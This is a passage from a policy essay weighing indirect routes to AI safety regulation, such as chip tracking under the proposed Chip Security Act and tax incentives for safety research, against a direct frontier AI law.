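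A reliable record of chip locations would show which sites could carry out a very large training run. If a site that had declared 5,000 chips turned out to have 32,000, inspectors would know to visit it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes finding AI computing power mainly by tracking chips and their supply chain, because secret data centres may be hard to detect in other ways. It adds that export controls make this easier by concentrating the chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate.

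But the record would not show what the chips were being used for. The same 32,000 could be used to train a frontier model, run a chatbot or forecast the weather. It would not show who was using them either, because a company can rent chips in another country without importing any. A developer could also split a training run among several sites, each too small to be noticed. And some dangerous work, such as using a model to help design a weapon, may need little computing power.

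To learn how customers use chips, an inspector would need other information. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing cloud companies' logs and bills, which would show how much computing each customer had bought. The companies would have to share this information with one another, since a customer could otherwise stay under a limit by dividing its work among them. The audits would measure only the amount of computing, so someone would still have to test the resulting model to find out whether it was dangerous.

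### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The bill entered both chambers in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders have agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with two other chip bills. Her anonymous sources said the last lawmaker whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December.

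As of 4 December, the final text was not public and the Act was not law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one will probably pass. But late changes are possible. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led lobbying that got a different chip measure removed from that year's bill.

Eastland's sources said the chip bills had changed little during the negotiations. The closest guide to the details is therefore the version that the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered as an amendment in June, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It sets these deadlines:

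| Step | Time allowed | Date if the Act becomes law at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends methods to Congress | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes draft rules | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | One year | End of 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger methods | Two years | End of 2028 |
| Commerce may require the stronger methods | Two years after the assessment | End of 2030 |

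The Commerce Department would choose which mechanisms to accept, such as timed messages, regular audits at the customer's site, or statements from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips. The June version does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or changes to hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

### The Act against the six tests

Tracking exported chips would only partly serve both export control and AI safety. To catch smuggling, the Commerce Department needs to know that a chip is not in China, but to oversee training runs, it would need to know how many chips are in each building and whether they are connected. A check that places a chip somewhere near Singapore is enough for the first purpose but nearly useless for the second. The exporter's cheapest option might be a periodic statement that all its chips are accounted for, which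 could provide even less information about how they are being used.

The Act would apply to the companies that design and export chips, which can act against smuggling. It would not apply to a developer that trains a dangerous model on legally obtained chips. The exception for chips inside the United States is an even bigger gap, because American developers do much of their largest training there.

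Checking compliance is a weak point for both goals. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to add work for the equivalent of ten full-time employees at BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. They would have to write the rules, process licences and prepare reports as well as look for violations.

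Smugglers may also try to deceive inspectors. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men set up fake servers with copied labels and serial numbers for an inspection, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit independent auditors to help, but no such system exists yet.

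Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, adds that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so a company could move things before the inspectors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but changes to the bill support the broader worry about checks. The March text required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report when a mechanism couldn't confirm that a chip had stayed where it should. Under the June text, Commerce "may" include that duty. A central record of chips and their users is also optional, and without one, anyone overseeing training runs would have little to consult.

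The Act might take effect in time to make smuggling harder, since Nvidia's software already exists. The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic requirement, and Rehman considers the later one-year limit far too long. Commerce can act before the deadline, though agencies often miss deadlines. The rules apply when someone exports or transfers a chip, so they might not cover chips already in a foreign data centre.

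The Act's best feature is the clear power it will give Commerce to require the checks if Congress passes it, so nobody will need to stretch an older law as in June 2026. But the June text covers who owns chips and where they are, not what they compute. An official who used it to supervise training runs would be repurposing it, with the legal risks that involves.

It's harder to say whether the checks would survive the loss of their original goal. Both parties support them, but only as long as the government wants to keep advanced chips from China, and that policy can change quickly. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its better chips to approved Chinese buyers. Commerce could also waive the Act's requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if it found that they unduly burdened American companies and if certain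 other conditions were met.

The checks would also serve an international agreement on AI. Avellar and Grunewald argue that using them against smuggling is a good way to test methods such an agreement would need. For now, this is the best safety argument for the Act. The Act does little to make today's models safer, but it could provide tools and trained inspectors for a later agreement that would otherwise take years to develop.

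### What the indirect route offers

Indirect regulation is quick when officials already have a suitable power, but not when they first have to write a rule, as the Act's deadlines show. Speed is therefore a reason to repurpose existing powers in emergencies, but a weak one for putting new safety measures into laws on other subjects.

An indirect measure can also attract people who disagree about AI safety. Some supporters of chip controls fear that AI will become uncontrollable and hope to slow the race between countries, while others want America to win it. Critics say the controls encourage other countries to build their own chip industries, which could make the race worse. And because supporters have different reasons for backing the controls, many would have no reason to defend them if they stopped helping America compete.

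The last argument for indirect rules is that legislatures can deadlock. From January the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to pass an AI law over President Trump's veto. Adding a clause to a defence bill that the president wants to sign avoids the need for an override. But the same bill could also include a direct rule, such as a safety duty for frontier developers, if there were enough support to keep it there.

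### Objections and replies

The June 2026 order showed why critics of the indirect route worry that officials will use it arbitrarily. Officials can avoid much of the problem by publishing their conditions, as Italy's Garante did for ChatGPT. But this depends on officials choosing to publish them, whereas a direct law can require it.

Indirect rules can also conceal the government's aims. Opponents of chip tracking already suspect that it will lead to remote control of chips. If the government quietly used location data to watch foreign training runs, it would confirm those suspicions and give customers abroad a reason to buy from someone else. Officials could state the safety goal openly, but they may hesitate because some members of the coalition agreed to fight smuggling and would not have agreed to regulate AI development. A measure is less likely to last the more it depends on people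 not noticing its second purpose.

Another worry is that a weak rule gives false reassurance by letting politicians say they have dealt with the problem, much as makers of lead additives pointed to catalytic converters. Supporters reply that weak rules prepare the way for stronger ones through the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a larger one. When Beaman and colleagues combined the research on this effect in 1983, they found mixed results, including some in the opposite direction. The studies also looked at individuals rather than parliaments.

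Finally, campaigning for chip tracking takes time away from campaigning for a law on dangerous models. This matters most to those who think that extremely dangerous AI could arrive within a few years and that only a strict international limit would be enough. But endorsing a bill that is already moving takes little effort, and the Chip Security Act doesn't compete with a stronger bill on the same subject. Strict measures also depend on some modest ones, since a government can't enforce a limit on large training runs if it doesn't know who has the chips. This objection applies more strongly to groups that make weak rules their main work.

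### Paying for safety instead

Governments can also reward safety without requiring it. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that incentives suit a time when Washington opposes new restrictions, because they impose no costs on companies that decline them. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes:

- tax credits for research on AI safety
- a tax reduction, of perhaps 10%, for customers who buy certified AI services
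- priority in government purchasing for developers with good safety records
- a presidential medal and a public ranking of developers.

The model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewards companies for developing drugs for rare diseases. Drug companies already had money, but the act's credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel thinks AI developers have a similar problem. OpenAI once promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but according to Arbel the team got only 1% to 2%.

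Safety research is hard to distinguish from research that only makes a model more capable. Many safety test scores rise with general ability, so a developer could claim the subsidy for work that makes its models no safer. Arbel replies that auditors can check claims, and that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make no economic sense.

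That reply is incomplete, because developers can collect the money more easily by claiming it for research they already do. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research and the government introduces a 20% credit. The developer can claim $20 million without changing anything. If the credit leads it to spend $110 million, the government pays $22 million for $10 million of extra research. A credit only for spending above the previous year's level would cost $2 million for the same increase, though auditors would still have to decide what counts as safety.

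Arbel's claim that companies can't easily fake prestige is doubtful for a public ranking, because developers could train their models to do well on whatever it measures, much as some carmakers designed for one crash-test dummy. Worksites in a voluntary OSHA safety award scheme have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but the scheme may not account for all of this difference, because safer workplaces are probably more likely to join.

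One advantage of incentives over indirect rules is that safety is their stated purpose, so someone has to define it and check for it. Arbel expects the resulting standards and auditors to make later mandates more effective, and courts could use the best practices to decide whether a developer was negligent. But a developer that cares little about safety can ignore a tax credit, and it may be the one that most needs to change.

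### When a direct law is better

Supporters of an explicit AI law want duties that apply to every frontier developer. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government power to block the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, according to Lau and colleagues. In November, Representative Lori Trahan published a new outline of the House's FRONTIER Act. It would set a federal minimum for safeguards and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Trahan's version also adds audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

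A direct safety law could be written to pass several of the tests. Legislators can put the duties on developers, have people who understand AI models check compliance, and state the authority clearly. Because safety is the law's main goal, it also doesn't depend on lawmakers staying interested in a different one.

A direct law can still be late, as the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems show. It can also depend on a proxy that stops working, such as a computing-power threshold, though its officials at least have a reason to notice and correct this.

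The choice depends largely on where the danger is. Only the developer can protect its weights, test a model before anyone uses it, or control what its models do inside the company. Privacy, export and electricity rules only occasionally affect this work, so a direct law is needed to cover it. Using a power that officials already have under another law makes more sense when a particular product is causing harm now, a limited change would fix it, and officials can undo the order if they are wrong.

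A direct law can follow an indirect rule, as the Clean Water Act followed the 1899 law on rivers. To encourage the same sequence for AI, legislators could make an emergency order on an AI model expire after a fixed period, say 180 days, unless they extend it or replace it with a proper rule. This would prevent a temporary measure from becoming permanent by default, but if Congress were still deadlocked when the order expired, the safeguard would no longer be compulsory.
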